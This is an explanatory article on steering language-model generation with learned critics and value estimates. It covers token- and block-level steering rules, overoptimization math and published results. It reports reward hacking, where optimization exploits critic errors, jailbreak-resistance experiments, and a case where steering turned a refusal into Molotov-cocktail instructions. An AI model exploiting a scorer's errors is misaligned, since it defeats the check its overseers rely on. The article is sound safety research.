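# Safety risks of steering language model generation with learned value estimates

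## What a learned value estimate is

Value-guided generation is a family of methods for controlling what a language model writes while it is writing. A language model produces text one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token. Value-guided generation adds a second learned model, the critic, which scores partial or finished outputs, and the system prefers continuations with higher scores. Much of the appeal is that the base model, which does the writing, keeps its weights unchanged. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov et al., 2026) notes that retraining a model is expensive, can reduce its general abilities, and has to be repeated whenever the objective or the base model changes.

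The critic is a trained model and makes mistakes. Because the system acts on the critic's scores, a mistake can change the text the reader sees. The amount of harm depends on what the score estimates and where its errors come from, and both vary a good deal between critics.

### Writing as a sequence of choices

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards for its actions. The state is the prefix, which is the prompt plus whatever the model has written so far. The action is the next piece of text. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) sets up mathematical problem solving this way, with one reasoning step as the action. Appending a step to the prefix gives the next prefix, and the only randomness is in which step the base model writes. The possible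 solutions therefore form a tree, with the prompt at the root and a finished solution at the tip of each branch. Einbinder and colleagues use single tokens as the actions instead. The choice of unit determines how often a critic can intervene. For a 400-token answer written in eight steps, it can intervene eight times if the actions are steps, or 400 times if they are tokens.

The reward arrives only at the end. Write x for the prompt, y for the finished output and r(x, y) for the reward, which is the quality or safety of the whole output. A half-written answer has no reward yet, so something else has to stand in for it. The true value of a prefix is the reward to expect, on average, if the base model carries on from there:

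V(x, y_1:t) = E[ r(x, y) | x, y_1:t ]

Here y_1:t is the first t tokens of the output, and the average is over every continuation the base model might produce, each weighted by its probability. If the reward is 1 for a safe output and 0 for an unsafe one, V is the probability that the finished output is safe.

Suppose someone asks why bleach and ammonia are a dangerous mix. The model writes "Together they release a toxic gas." Perhaps 98 in 100 continuations from here are harmless, so the value is 0.98. The model then writes "You can produce a dangerous amount by". Many of the likely continuations are now instructions, so the value might drop to 0.4. The next words are "accident in a small bathroom, so open a window", and the value rises to 0.97. (The numbers are invented.) The answer contained nothing harmful when the value dropped; the value fell because of what was likely to come next.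 If the model had written out instructions, no later apology would have raised the value again, at least under a reward that counts any output containing such instructions as unsafe.

The true value describes how the base model would continue without steering. If a critic keeps steering after this prefix, the actual chance of a safe ending will be different, and higher if the critic is good. The average outcome also depends on which model writes the continuation, as Nikulkov (2026) points out in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, so a critic trained on a fixed dataset learns to forecast the endings typical of that dataset. When it is used with another base model, its estimates therefore measure something slightly different from that model's true value.

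Some researchers define value by the best continuation rather than the average one. Cinquin and colleagues give a prefix a value of 1 if any continuation leads to a correct and validly reasoned solution. This definition suits a search through mathematical solutions, where one good path is enough. It is close to useless for safety, because almost any prefix that is not already harmful has some harmless ending, and safety depends on how likely a harmful one is.

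### Kinds of critic

| Critic | What it scores | What a high score means |
|---|---|---|
| Value model | Any prefix | The base model will probably finish well from here |
| Outcome reward model | Finished outputs only | The whole output is good |
| Process reward model that forecasts success | Each step of a partial solution | The solution will probably end correctly |
| Process reward model that locates errors | Each step of a partial solution | No step so far contains a mistake |

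Published work uses these terms less consistently than the table does. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses "outcome reward model" for a critic that scores only final answers. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) uses the term for a model that predicts at every token whether the answer will be correct, and notes that such a model is very close to a value function.

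The term that causes the most confusion is "process reward model" (PRM), which can mean a model that judges whether the current step is correct or one that predicts whether the solution will end up correct. A footnote in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) acknowledges both meanings before adopting the first. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) reserves "PRM" for the first and calls the second a value model. In practice, many models called PRMs are value models in this sense.

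The two kinds of score respond differently when a model repairs an error. If a solution has an arithmetic error in step three that the model corrects in step five, a success forecast dips at step three and recovers at step five. An error locator marks the prefix as faulty at step three and should keep doing so, because under the definition in *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026), once a prefix contains an error, every longer prefix contains it too. A low success forecast therefore means the solution is currently likely to fail, but a low score from an error locator may reflect an error that has since been repaired.

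In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) had to rate solutions differently for the two widely used PRMs they compared. Skywork-o1-Open-PRM estimates the probability of success, so they rated a whole solution by the score of its last step. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B locates the first error, so they used the lowest score of any step. They warn that the two sets of scores are not directly comparable. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) describes a third kind of score, which includes the progress made since the previous step, so a promising prefix can get a low score if the latest step added nothing.

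The same distinction applies to safety. A classifier that scores whether the text so far is harmful would have passed the bleach answer at every point, while a value model's estimate would have dipped in the middle. Both would have been correct, because the value model predicts how the finished answer will turn out.

It also complicates the evidence on how good critics are. Cinquin and colleagues tested the Qwen model as a forecaster of success and found that its scores correlated with the correctness of the final answer at about 0.5 near the end of a solution, but only about 0.37 ten steps earlier. Some of that weakness may come from using a model that locates errors to forecast success. Some decline is also unavoidable, because less is settled early in a solution, so even the exact true value would correlate less with the outcome then than near the end.

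### How developers train critics

The most direct method is to have a model complete a prefix many times and count how many completions turn out well. If K of N succeed, K/N is an estimate of the true value, and the critic learns to predict it. Zhang and colleagues did this with eight completions per step, for several responses to each of roughly 500,000 mathematical questions. They tried both a soft label, which is the fraction of completions that reach the right answer, and a hard label, which marks a step as correct if any of the eight does. The hard label reflects something nearer the best completion than the average one, so the two can differ widely. If the model succeeds from a prefix one time in ten, the soft label averages 0.1, but the hard label is "correct" 57% of the time.

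Li and colleagues stress that estimates from small samples are noisy. Their training data had 16 completions per prefix, so if a prefix has an even chance of success, the measured fraction of successes has a standard error of about 0.12. They train their critic on the count itself so that it can learn how far to trust each estimate. Small samples are a problem for safety because they often miss rare harms. If one continuation in a hundred is harmful, a sample of eight completions will contain no harmful ones 92% of the time, and the prefix will be labelled with a perfect score.

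A second complaint about completion counts is that they mislabel steps. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) illustrates how a wrong step gets a high score when the model later corrects itself, and a right step gets a low score when the model later makes a mistake. This is a problem if the critic is supposed to locate errors, but if it is supposed to estimate value, a mistake that the model reliably repairs should get a high score. The results of Zhang and colleagues fit this distinction. On ProcessBench, a test of finding the first wrong step, the critic they trained on completion counts scored 40.1, while one trained on human step labels scored 56.5 with less than a third as much data. The critic trained on completion counts was slightly better at picking the best of eight finished answers, scoring 65.9% against 64.9%.

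Completing every prefix many times takes a lot of compute. Einbinder and colleagues use less by labelling each finished output as safe or unsafe and training a small network to predict that label from the base model's internal activations at every token. Each prefix then has only one completion, so the network has to average across similar prefixes. Because unsafe outputs are scarce in such data, the researchers weight the training towards hard examples.

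The other main source is preference pairs, in which people or another model choose the better of two answers to the same prompt. The usual training rule, the Bradley-Terry model, sets the probability that answer i beats answer j to σ(r_i − r_j), where r_i and r_j are the critic's scores and σ is the S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. Lambert notes that only the difference between scores matters. Adding ten to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged, so a score of 3 has no meaning by itself, unlike a probability of 0.3.

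This training normally uses only the score at the last token, so scores partway through an answer are close to meaningless and a poor guide for steering partial outputs. Nikulkov found that a standard reward model built on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 picked the preferred answer 90.3% of the time when given both complete answers, but only 52.0% of the time when given the first half of each, where chance is 50%.

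To fix this, Nikulkov adds two penalties during training. One pulls the score at each token towards the final score, and the other pulls it towards the score at the next token. Both are standard ways to train a value function, known in reinforcement learning as Monte Carlo and temporal-difference targets. For the same 8-billion-parameter model, accuracy halfway through a response rose to 74.3%, and accuracy at the end did not fall. When a critic of this kind scored a list of Fibonacci numbers with a 10 where the 8 should be, its score dropped sharply at the wrong number and then partly recovered as correct ones followed. The scores still only approximate the expected final reward, with larger errors on short prefixes.

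Developers can also derive a critic from preference data indirectly. They tune a copy of a model on the preference pairs, then score a prefix by how much tuning raised or lowered its log-probability. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) call this an implicit value function in *Inference-Time Language Model Alignment via Integrated Value Guidance*. It measures value under the tuned model's behaviour, which is not quite the V defined above.

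The last route is to reuse an existing critic. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common algorithm for training language models with rewards, trains a value model, or critic, alongside the language model. Lambert describes it as an extra copy of the language model that predicts, at each token, how much reward is still to come. PPO uses this prediction as a baseline and makes tokens more likely when they lead to more reward than predicted. After training, developers can keep the value model and use it to guide generation. Its predictions suit the language model as it was late in training, and they usually include a penalty for drifting from the original model, so they are not pure estimates of quality or safety.

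All of these methods train the critic on labels that stand in for the true reward, the quality or safety that people actually want. In the experiments of Einbinder and colleagues, for example, a language model decides which outputs count as safe. A critic can therefore score an output wrongly either by mispredicting its label or by correctly predicting a label that is itself wrong.

### Distance from the base model and overoptimization

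Steering changes which outputs are likely, and researchers need a measure of how much. The usual one is the KL divergence (Kullback-Leibler divergence). With P for the steered distribution of outputs and Q for the base model's,

KL(P‖Q) = E_P[ log P(y) − log Q(y) ]

The divergence is the average, over outputs sampled from the steered system, of the logarithm of how many times more likely steering made each output. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A divergence of zero means that steering changed nothing. If steering rules out half of the base model's probability and scales up the rest evenly, every surviving output becomes twice as likely and the divergence is log 2, or about 0.69 nats. The divergence is not a true distance, since swapping P and Q can give a different number, but it allows comparisons between methods that change the model's outputs in very different ways.

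Optimizing outputs slightly for a reasonable critic's score usually improves them. With further optimization, the critic's score can keep rising while the true reward falls, which is called overoptimization or reward hacking. Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting, in which a model memorizes its training examples and does badly on new ones. An overoptimized system still scores well on new prompts, but the critic's score does not quite measure quality. With enough optimization, the system produces outputs whose high scores have little to do with quality, such as answers that repeat rare tokens the reward model happens to score highly.

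This raises two safety questions. The first is how selection affects a critic's errors. A critic might be accurate on average over everything the base model writes, but a system that searches for high scores does not return an average output. Researchers disagree about whether such a search exploits the errors more than training against the same critic would. The second question is whether the estimates can warn of harm. A critic can be used to monitor text without changing it, raising an alarm when the value of the prefix falls, as it did halfway through the bleach answer. Because the text has not been selected for its score, the errors that matter here are false alarms over sentences that would have turned out harmless and harmful answers whose estimated value never dropped.

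## How value estimates steer generation

A critic's score affects the text only through a rule that uses it to choose between tokens, passages or whole answers. Common rules differ in how often they use the critic and how strongly they favour a candidate that scores slightly higher than the others. Both factors affect how much harm one badly overrated candidate can do.

A small invented example shows the difference. The base model is about to write one of three tokens:

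| Token | Base probability | Estimated safety | True safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.30 |

The critic is right about A and B and badly wrong about C. Without steering, the output ends safely 66% of the time.

### Choosing token by token

Exponential reweighting multiplies each token's base probability by a factor that grows with its value:

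π_λ(y_t | x, y_1:t−1) ∝ π(y_t | x, y_1:t−1) · exp(λ V(x, y_1:t))

Here π is the base model's probability, λ sets the strength of steering, and ∝ means that the results must be rescaled to sum to 1. At each position the base model proposes probabilities, the critic scores the candidates, and the system multiplies, rescales and samples. With λ = 5, the products for A, B and C are 14.1, 22.5 and 5.8, which rescale to 0.33, 0.53 and 0.14. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2023) is one of several papers that use this method. The rule maximizes the average estimated value minus 1/λ times the KL divergence from the base model, so no other rule with the same divergence achieves a higher average estimated value at that step. This guarantee covers only the estimate, so it holds even when the critic is wrong.

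Scoring every token in the vocabulary would be slow, so *Evolutionary Guided Decoding* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) scores only the most likely tokens and gives the rest the value of the current prefix.

A second rule adds the score instead of multiplying by it. In *ARGS* (2024), Khanov, Burapacheep and Li take the k most likely tokens, score each resulting prefix with a reward model, and compute

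s(v) = LM(v | prefix) + w · r(prefix, v)

where LM is the base model's own output for token v and w is the weight on the reward. The greedy version picks the token with the highest sum, and another version samples among the k tokens. If LM is the base probability, greedy ARGS picks A in the example for any w below 1.5, B for w between 1.5 and 4, and C above that.

Khanov and colleagues tested the method on dialogue prompts and raised the average reward by 19.56% over ordinary greedy decoding, although they used the same reward model to guide the text and to score it. When they increased w too far, the average reward fell. This differs from overoptimization because the score from the guiding reward model itself went down. They attribute the drop to a large w favouring short-term reward. Another possible cause is that the reward model was trained only on complete answers.

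The third rule removes every token whose value falls below a threshold c and rescales the rest:

π_c(y_t | x, y_1:t−1) = π(y_t | x, y_1:t−1) · 1{V(x, y_1:t) ≥ c} / Z_c

The indicator 1{…} is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and Z_c is the total base probability of the tokens that pass. With c = 0.8, the filter removes A, and B and C keep their 5-to-1 ratio, at 0.83 and 0.17. Einbinder and colleagues call this value-filtered decoding and prove that it is the smallest change, measured by KL divergence, that excludes every token with a value below c. Their program draws up to 40 tokens from the base model and keeps the first that passes. If all 40 fail, it keeps the one with the highest value.

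That fallback always takes the top score, which is the simplest rule. In the example, it picks C every time.

| Rule | A | B | C | Average estimated safety | Average true safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Reweighting, λ = 5 | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.14 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| Filtering, c = 0.8 | 0 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| Top score | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.30 |

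The filter does best here, but the comparison favors it because it moves much further from the base model (1.20 nats, against 0.29 for reweighting). Reweighting moves as far when λ is about 17, and true safety is then 0.71, still below the filter's 0.80. The filter ignores differences above the threshold, so C's extra 0.05 gives it no advantage over B, whereas strong reweighting still favors C for it.

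The filter's result depends heavily on the threshold, though. At c = 0.92, the filter would leave only C. The same would happen at c = 0.8 if the critic slightly underrated B, at 0.79. True safety would then be 0.30, while reweighting with λ = 5 would still give 0.67.

The example also shows overoptimization on a small scale. As λ rises from 0 to 50, average estimated safety keeps rising, from 0.69 to 0.94. True safety rises from 0.66 at λ = 0 to 0.72 at 5 and 0.74 at 10, then falls to 0.69 at 20 and 0.47 at 50.

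Some token-level methods need no separately trained critic. Liu, Zhou and colleagues get an implicit value function by comparing a tuned model with its untuned version. To steer a base model, they multiply each of its token probabilities by the ratio of the tuned model's probability to the untuned model's, with the ratio raised to a power β. They found that this implicit score worked better than a trained value model for choosing tokens, but worse for ranking longer passages.

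Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) go further in *Alignment-Aware Decoding* and pick the token with the highest ratio. Without a safeguard, this typically produces degenerate text, because a tiny absolute change in a rare token's probability can produce a huge ratio. They therefore consider only tokens whose probability under the tuned model is at least a set fraction of the most likely token's. In the example, a cutoff of one tenth applied to the base probabilities would exclude C, since 0.05 is less than a tenth of 0.70.

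### Choosing between longer passages

Best-of-n intervenes only once, after the base model has written n complete answers. The critic scores each answer, and the system returns the one with the highest score. Because the critic never scores partial answers, an outcome reward model is sufficient.

Blockwise selection applies the same idea to shorter pieces. The base model writes K continuations of, say, 16 tokens, the system keeps the one with the highest estimated value, and the process repeats. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that this method becomes best-of-K when a block is as long as the whole answer. In the paper's test on 1,024 dialogue prompts, which judged outputs by the worst of several rewards, choosing among four candidates per 16-token block beat choosing the best of 16 complete answers of up to 256 tokens.

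Four choices at each of 16 blocks allow about four billion combinations, and the system finds a good one by scoring only 64 blocks. The same search can also find outputs that the critic overrates.

Blockwise beam search keeps several partial answers instead of one. In *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) fix a budget of N blocks per round and a width w. In each round, they generate w continuations of each of N/w partial answers, score all N results, and keep the best N/w for the next round. At the end, the system must choose among the finished answers by top score or by a vote.

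Monte Carlo tree search, which game-playing programs such as AlphaGo made famous, looks ahead before committing to each token. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2023), in *Don't throw away your value model!*, use it with the value model left over from PPO training. For every token they run a number of simulations, each with four stages:

1. Select. Starting from the current prefix, move down the tree of possible continuations by repeatedly choosing the action a that maximizes Q(s, a) + c · p(a | s) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s′)). Q is the value estimated so far, p is the language model's probability, N counts visits, s′ is the prefix that a leads to, and c is a constant. The second term favours likely tokens that the search has rarely tried.
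2. Expand. On reaching a new prefix, add its most likely next tokens to the tree.
3. Evaluate. Score the new prefix with the value model.
4. Back up. Pass the score back along the path, updating the averages and visit counts.

After the last simulation, the system chooses the next token according to how often the search visited each option. Averaging over many prefixes reduces the effect of any single inaccurate score, but the search also visits branches more often when their early scores are high.

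Liu, Cohen and colleagues used a search guided by a value model to reduce the toxicity of generated text by 34%, relative to ordinary sampling from the same PPO-trained model. In a separate task, steering sentiment, the search raised the success rate by 34 percentage points for positive text and 26 for negative, while best-of-50 with the same value model gave little or no improvement.

The costs vary as much as the methods do. For a 400-token answer, they come to roughly this (the settings are illustrative):

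| Rule | Base-model work | Critic scores |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighting or ARGS over 10 tokens | 400 tokens | 4,000 |
| Filtering | 400 tokens | 400 if every token passes |
| Blockwise beam search, 4 partial answers × 4 continuations of 16 tokens | 6,400 tokens | 400 |
| Tree search, 50 simulations per token | 20,000 next-token predictions | 20,000 |
| Best-of-16 | 6,400 tokens | 16 |

If the critic is a separate language model, as in ARGS, producing 4,000 scores takes a lot of compute. A small network that reads the base model's internal activations needs far less. A blockwise system also shortens the wait, because it can show the reader its first block almost at once, while best-of-n has to finish every answer before it can show anything.

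Papers from 2026 use these rules as research tools. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) uses ARGS and best-of-n as baselines, along with rejection sampling, which keeps drawing outputs until one scores high enough. Einbinder and colleagues released a version of their filter for vLLM, an open-source program for running language models efficiently. Their experiments used standard datasets, not live users, so the results don't show how widely AI companies steer products this way.

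### How errors pass through the rules

Einbinder and colleagues use three propositions to argue that filtering is more robust to a critic's errors than reweighting is. In the first two, they assume that no estimate is wrong by more than η and consider how far such errors could shift the next-token probabilities from those an exact critic would give. They measure the shift by total variation distance, the largest change in the probability of any set of tokens, which runs from 0 to 1.

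For reweighting, the shift is at most tanh(λη/2), which rises from 0 and levels off at 1 as λη grows. For filtering, errors can wrongly remove or admit only tokens whose true values are within η of the threshold. Let M₊ be the total base probability of the tokens that could be wrongly removed, and M₋ that of the tokens that could be wrongly admitted. The largest possible shift is then the greater of M₊/Z_c and M₋/(Z_c − M₊ + M₋).

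Suppose the errors in the three-token example were at most 0.1. With c = 0.8, they would not change the filter's output, because no true value is that close to the threshold. For reweighting with λ = 5, the bound is 0.24. But the critic's actual error on C is 0.65, and with errors that large, the worst case for the filter is 1 and the bound for reweighting is 0.93. The filter therefore has an advantage when errors are small and true values are far from the threshold, but it does not protect against large errors like the one on C.

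The third proposition compares the average true value of the token chosen by filtering with that of the token chosen by reweighting, when errors push every estimate towards the threshold c by η. Let M be the probability that the filter picks a token whose true value is below c, and P the probability that reweighting picks one whose true value is above c. If the base model's average value is below c, with and without the errors, the filter's average is higher by at least 2η(1 − M − P), which is positive whenever M + P is less than 1. The researchers acknowledge that this is a toy model of error.

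They also tested robustness directly by adding random noise to the value estimates. Across three datasets and five noise levels, including zero, the filter produced a higher share of safe outputs than Controlled Decoding in 14 of 15 comparisons. This is weaker evidence than the count suggests, because Controlled Decoding ran with λ = 0.2, the lowest strength the researchers tried elsewhere. At that strength, it multiplies the odds of a token of value 1 over a token of value 0 by only 1.22, and noise can hardly alter such a mild preference.

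The filter was also ahead of Controlled Decoding without any noise, and on one dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF, noise hurt it more. Its share of safe outputs fell from 93.5% without noise to 87.5% at the highest noise level, while Controlled Decoding's share was 79.5% at both levels. The experiment shows that the filter still helps when the critic is noisy, but not how the two rules compare when both steer strongly.

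### Measured gains in safety

The main experiments of Einbinder and colleagues covered three open models of modest size and three collections of prompts, many of them harmful. All the steering methods used the same critic, so differences between them came from the rules and their settings. The filter's main setting, α, caps the share of safe outputs that it may disturb, and the researchers choose the threshold c to respect that cap. On HH-RLHF, a set of dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness, the base model gave safe answers 84% of the time. With up to 40 candidates per token, the filter gave these results:

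| α | Safe | Helpful | Identical to the base model's output | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 83.0% | 50.0% | 83.2% | 68.9 |
| 0.25 | 89.5% | 47.5% | 63.6% | 65.4 |
| 0.45 | 93.5% | 45.0% | 44.2% | 61.7 |
| 0.65 | 96.0% | 43.0% | 31.4% | 57.4 |
| 0.85 | 96.0% | 42.0% | 12.8% | 44.7 |

At the strictest cap, the filter left most outputs unchanged and brought no measurable gain in safety. At α = 0.65, it cut unsafe answers from 16% to 4%. Raising α further brought no additional gain, and at α = 0.85 the fallback rate reached 68%, so the system often resorted to the top score. Helpfulness declined, but this is hard to interpret because the grading instructions count compliance with a criminal request as helpful and a refusal as unhelpful. Some of the decline therefore reflects the filter working as intended.

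The filter's clearest advantage over ARGS, Controlled Decoding and CARDS (a rejection-sampling method) was that it preserved more of the base model's text. The other methods changed every output. The filter's trade-off between safety and helpfulness was similar or somewhat better on two datasets, and no better on PKU-SafeRLHF.

All of these numbers depend on one language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which both labelled the critic's training data and graded the final outputs. The researchers agreed with its safety labels in 256 of the 280 cases they checked, but if the model makes consistent errors, a critic can learn them and the grading will count them as successes.

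Steering also made some individual answers worse. When asked about Molotov cocktails, the base model refused and suggested safer topics. The filtered version began with the same refusal but then started to describe how to make a Molotov cocktail. A filter that raises average safety can still make individual answers worse, because changing one token can change the rest of the answer.

Larger gains are possible when the base model starts out less safe. Liu, Li and colleagues used blockwise beam search against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. On 200 test prompts, the share of safe responses rose from 92.87% to 97.48% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 65.27% to 86.17% for a version with its safety training undone. In both cases, the critic trained on the unsafe model's outputs worked better, possibly because those outputs were more varied. The training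 and test prompts came from the same benchmark, so the result is weak evidence of how well the method handles unfamiliar attacks.

Many attacks unfold over several messages, each harmless alone. Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham (2026), in *Robust Critics*, trained critics to estimate how well a whole conversation will go. At each turn, the language model writes five guesses about what the user wants. A critic scores them, and the system picks one at random, favouring high scores. The model then writes five replies based on that guess, and a second critic guides the choice among them in the same way, which amounts to a softened best-of-n. The reward includes both helping benign users and avoiding harmful output, so refusing everything scores poorly. The robust version adds a critic that compares each guess with the worst of the five, which is meant to guard against users who turn out to be hostile.

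Because the critics only need finished text, they can steer a model whose internals are inaccessible. Belaire and colleagues used critics built on the 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model to steer GPT-5.4-mini, a commercial OpenAI model:

| System | Attacks resisted, CARES-18K | Attacks resisted, WildJailbreak | Benign requests completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 45.9% | 48.3% | 99.0% and 98.0% |
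| With medium reasoning | 50.0% | 50.8% | 99.4% and 97.9% |
| With value critics only | 58.1% | 61.3% | 96.0% and 98.5% |
| With robust critics | 75.5% | 71.3% | 96.2% and 98.5% |

CARES-18K contains medical requests, and WildJailbreak contains general ones. Part of the improvement may come from making the model consider the user's intent, which could help even without a critic. But the value-only and robust systems both do that and still differ by 17 points on CARES-18K, so the choice of critic matters. On the smaller Zephyr model, the robust system resisted 62.5% of the medical attacks, slightly fewer than the 65.0% for an adversarially trained version of Zephyr. But it completed 95% of benign medical requests, compared with 80% for the adversarially trained version, and did much better on the three other sets of attacks.

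Language models played the users in all of these conversations, and grading used the same definition of reward as training. Even so, about a quarter of the attacks on the best system succeeded.

### Steering mathematical reasoning

Mathematics offers a cleaner test, because a program can check the final answer. Wang and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter critic on 2.5 million reasoning traces. They cut existing solutions at random points, had a small model finish them, and labelled every token of the continuation by whether the finished solution was correct, incorrect or incomplete. They then used the critic to guide a DeepSeek reasoning model of the same size on 120 competition problems, using blockwise beam search with 4,096-token blocks.

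One attempt per problem gave an average accuracy of 19.4%. With a budget of 256 generations, a simple majority vote reached 39.7%, a vote weighted by the critic's scores reached 43.2%, and search followed by a weighted vote reached 45.7%. Most of the improvement over a single attempt came from repeated sampling and voting. Steering the solutions during generation added 2.5 percentage points over the weighted vote, or about three problems. The critic used less than 1% of the computation.

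Two results are relevant to how much to trust the critic. Using blocks shorter than 4,096 tokens, which meant consulting the critic more often, lowered accuracy. Search also lost its advantage over plain best-of-n when the system returned the top-scoring final answer instead of taking a weighted vote.

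## Why choosing the top score favours overrated outputs

A candidate can get the top score because it is the best in the pool or because the critic overrates it the most. A larger pool contains better candidates but also larger scoring errors, so generating more candidates can improve the output, leave it unchanged or make it worse, depending on how the critic's errors are distributed. The simplest case to analyse is a single selection, in which the system scores n candidates once and keeps the top one. Step-by-step search repeats this selection many times, which adds other problems.

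### The bias of a maximum

Write the score of candidate i as

S_i = q_i + e_i

where q_i is its true quality and e_i is the critic's error. Suppose the errors are independent and Gaussian, with mean zero and standard deviation σ, so that the critic is right on average about every candidate. Suppose also that all n candidates are equally good. The top score then goes to the candidate with the largest error, and it overstates that candidate's quality by the expected maximum of n errors. For any positive number t,

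exp(t · E[max e]) ≤ E[exp(t · max e)] ≤ n · exp(t²σ²/2)

The first step uses Jensen's inequality. The second holds because the largest of n positive numbers is at most their sum, and each exp(t·e_i) has mean exp(t²σ²/2). Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives E[max e] ≤ (log n)/t + tσ²/2. The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2 log n)/σ, where it equals σ√(2 log n).

| Candidates | Average overstatement | σ√(2 log n) |
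|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03σ | 1.67σ |
| 16 | 1.77σ | 2.35σ |
| 100 | 2.51σ | 3.03σ |
| 1,000 | 3.24σ | 3.72σ |

The bias grows slowly with the number of candidates, but it matters when a system compares scores with a fixed safety threshold. If 16 prefixes each have a true value of 0.80 and the critic's errors have a standard deviation of 0.05, the top estimate will average 0.89. A filter that requires at least 0.85 would reject a prefix picked at random from the 16 84% of the time, but it would pass the top-scoring one 94% of the time.

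Real candidates differ in quality, and then selection does some good as well. If quality is also Gaussian, with standard deviation τ, the expected quality of a candidate with score s is

E[q | S = s] = E[q] + (s − E[q]) · τ²/(τ² + σ²)

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) proves a slightly more general version. When τ equals σ, half of the winner's apparent advantage is real. The top scorer among 16 candidates scores 2.5σ above average and is 1.25σ better than average, while the top scorer among 1,000 scores 4.6σ above average and is 2.3σ better. Under these assumptions, a wider search never does harm, because the winner's true quality grows with the pool even though the overstatement does too.

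### An estimate of the largest useful pool

Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, reach a more pessimistic conclusion from the same bias. They assume that a pool of n candidates contains exactly one correct candidate, whose quality is higher than that of the n − 1 wrong ones by a gap Δ. The best wrong score benefits from being a maximum, which raises it by about σ√(2 log(n − 1)). The correct candidate is a single draw, so it gets no such bonus. Setting the bonus equal to Δ and solving for n gives the largest useful pool:

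n̂ = 1 + exp(Δ²/2σ²)

In their version of beam search, each of k partial answers produces k continuations, so n = k² and the largest useful beam width is the square root of n̂, rounded down.

| Δ/σ | Largest useful pool | Largest useful beam width |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 | 1 |
| 2 | 8.4 | 2 |
| 3 | 91 | 9 |

The exponential makes the limit, n̂, very sensitive to the critic's accuracy. The limit is also conservative because, as Dalal and colleagues point out, beam search keeps k candidates, so the correct one can survive without ranking first, and real pools often contain several correct candidates. They conclude that n̂ is a lower bound and that search may continue to help beyond it. Elsewhere they write that wider search degrades performance beyond n̂, which does not follow from a lower bound.

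The approximation makes the limit even stricter. With Δ/σ = 2, the average of the best wrong score overtakes the correct candidate's at a pool size of 8 under the approximation, but only at about 28 when calculated exactly. Selection is still useful even at that crossing. In a pool of eight with one correct candidate, the correct one gets the top score 71% of the time, compared with 12.5% for a random pick.

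### The MR-BEN experiment

Dalal and colleagues tested their analysis on MR-BEN, a set of 5,975 questions in ten subjects, including mathematics, medicine and logic. They ran beam search with three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and two kinds of score. One was the model's own perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is under the model, with lower perplexity counting as better. The other came from Math-Shepherd, a PRM that estimates the probability that the latest step is correct. The figures are percentages of questions answered correctly:

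| Score and model | Width 1 | Width 2 | Width 3 | Width 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity, Qwen2.5 | 71.3 | 71.1 | 71.2 | 71.4 |
| Perplexity, Llama-3.1 | 59.7 | 58.4 | 58.5 | 54.3 |
| Perplexity, Mistral | 42.4 | 42.0 | 41.0 | 38.5 |
| PRM, Qwen2.5 | 71.7 | 73.8 | 73.9 | 75.1 |
| PRM, Llama-3.1 | 59.2 | 63.4 | 64.7 | 65.4 |
| PRM, Mistral | 42.3 | 50.8 | 47.9 | 51.2 |

Widening the search from 1 (no selection) to 4 with the PRM raised accuracy by 3.4 to 8.9 percentage points across all three models. Doing the same with perplexity left Qwen's accuracy unchanged and lowered Llama's by 5.4 points and Mistral's by 3.9. The gains are about twice their standard errors, but the two losses are only 1.2 to 1.5 times theirs, so the losses are much less certain.

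The experiment shows that the choice of score matters a great deal, but it hardly tests the formula. The researchers did not measure Δ or σ. They inferred a largest useful width of 1 for perplexity and at least 4 for the PRM from the same results that the formula was supposed to predict. They never reached a width at which PRM-guided search began to do worse, and could not easily test larger widths because at width 4 a single run on one subject took about a week on one graphics processor.

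Their case study has a similar weakness. In 25 cases where the single sample was right and the width-4 search was wrong, the search's answer consistently had the higher score. A search for high scores would usually produce this result, whatever caused the mistake. A more informative example is a biology question on which the search dropped a correct path for a wrong one over a score difference of 0.009. Across 2,770 selections in that subject, the top two candidates' scores were within 0.1 of each other 44% of the time. Many of these choices were close to random, although a near-tie between two correct candidates does no harm.

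### When the share of correct candidates stays the same

The formula's result depends mostly on the assumption that only one candidate is correct. Under that assumption, the correct share falls from one in four in a pool of four to one in 256 in a pool of 256. Dalal and colleagues used independent samples from a language model, for which the correct share stays the same on average as the pool grows. If one sample in five is correct, a pool of 50 contains ten correct candidates on average. The highest score among the correct candidates then gets the same kind of bonus.

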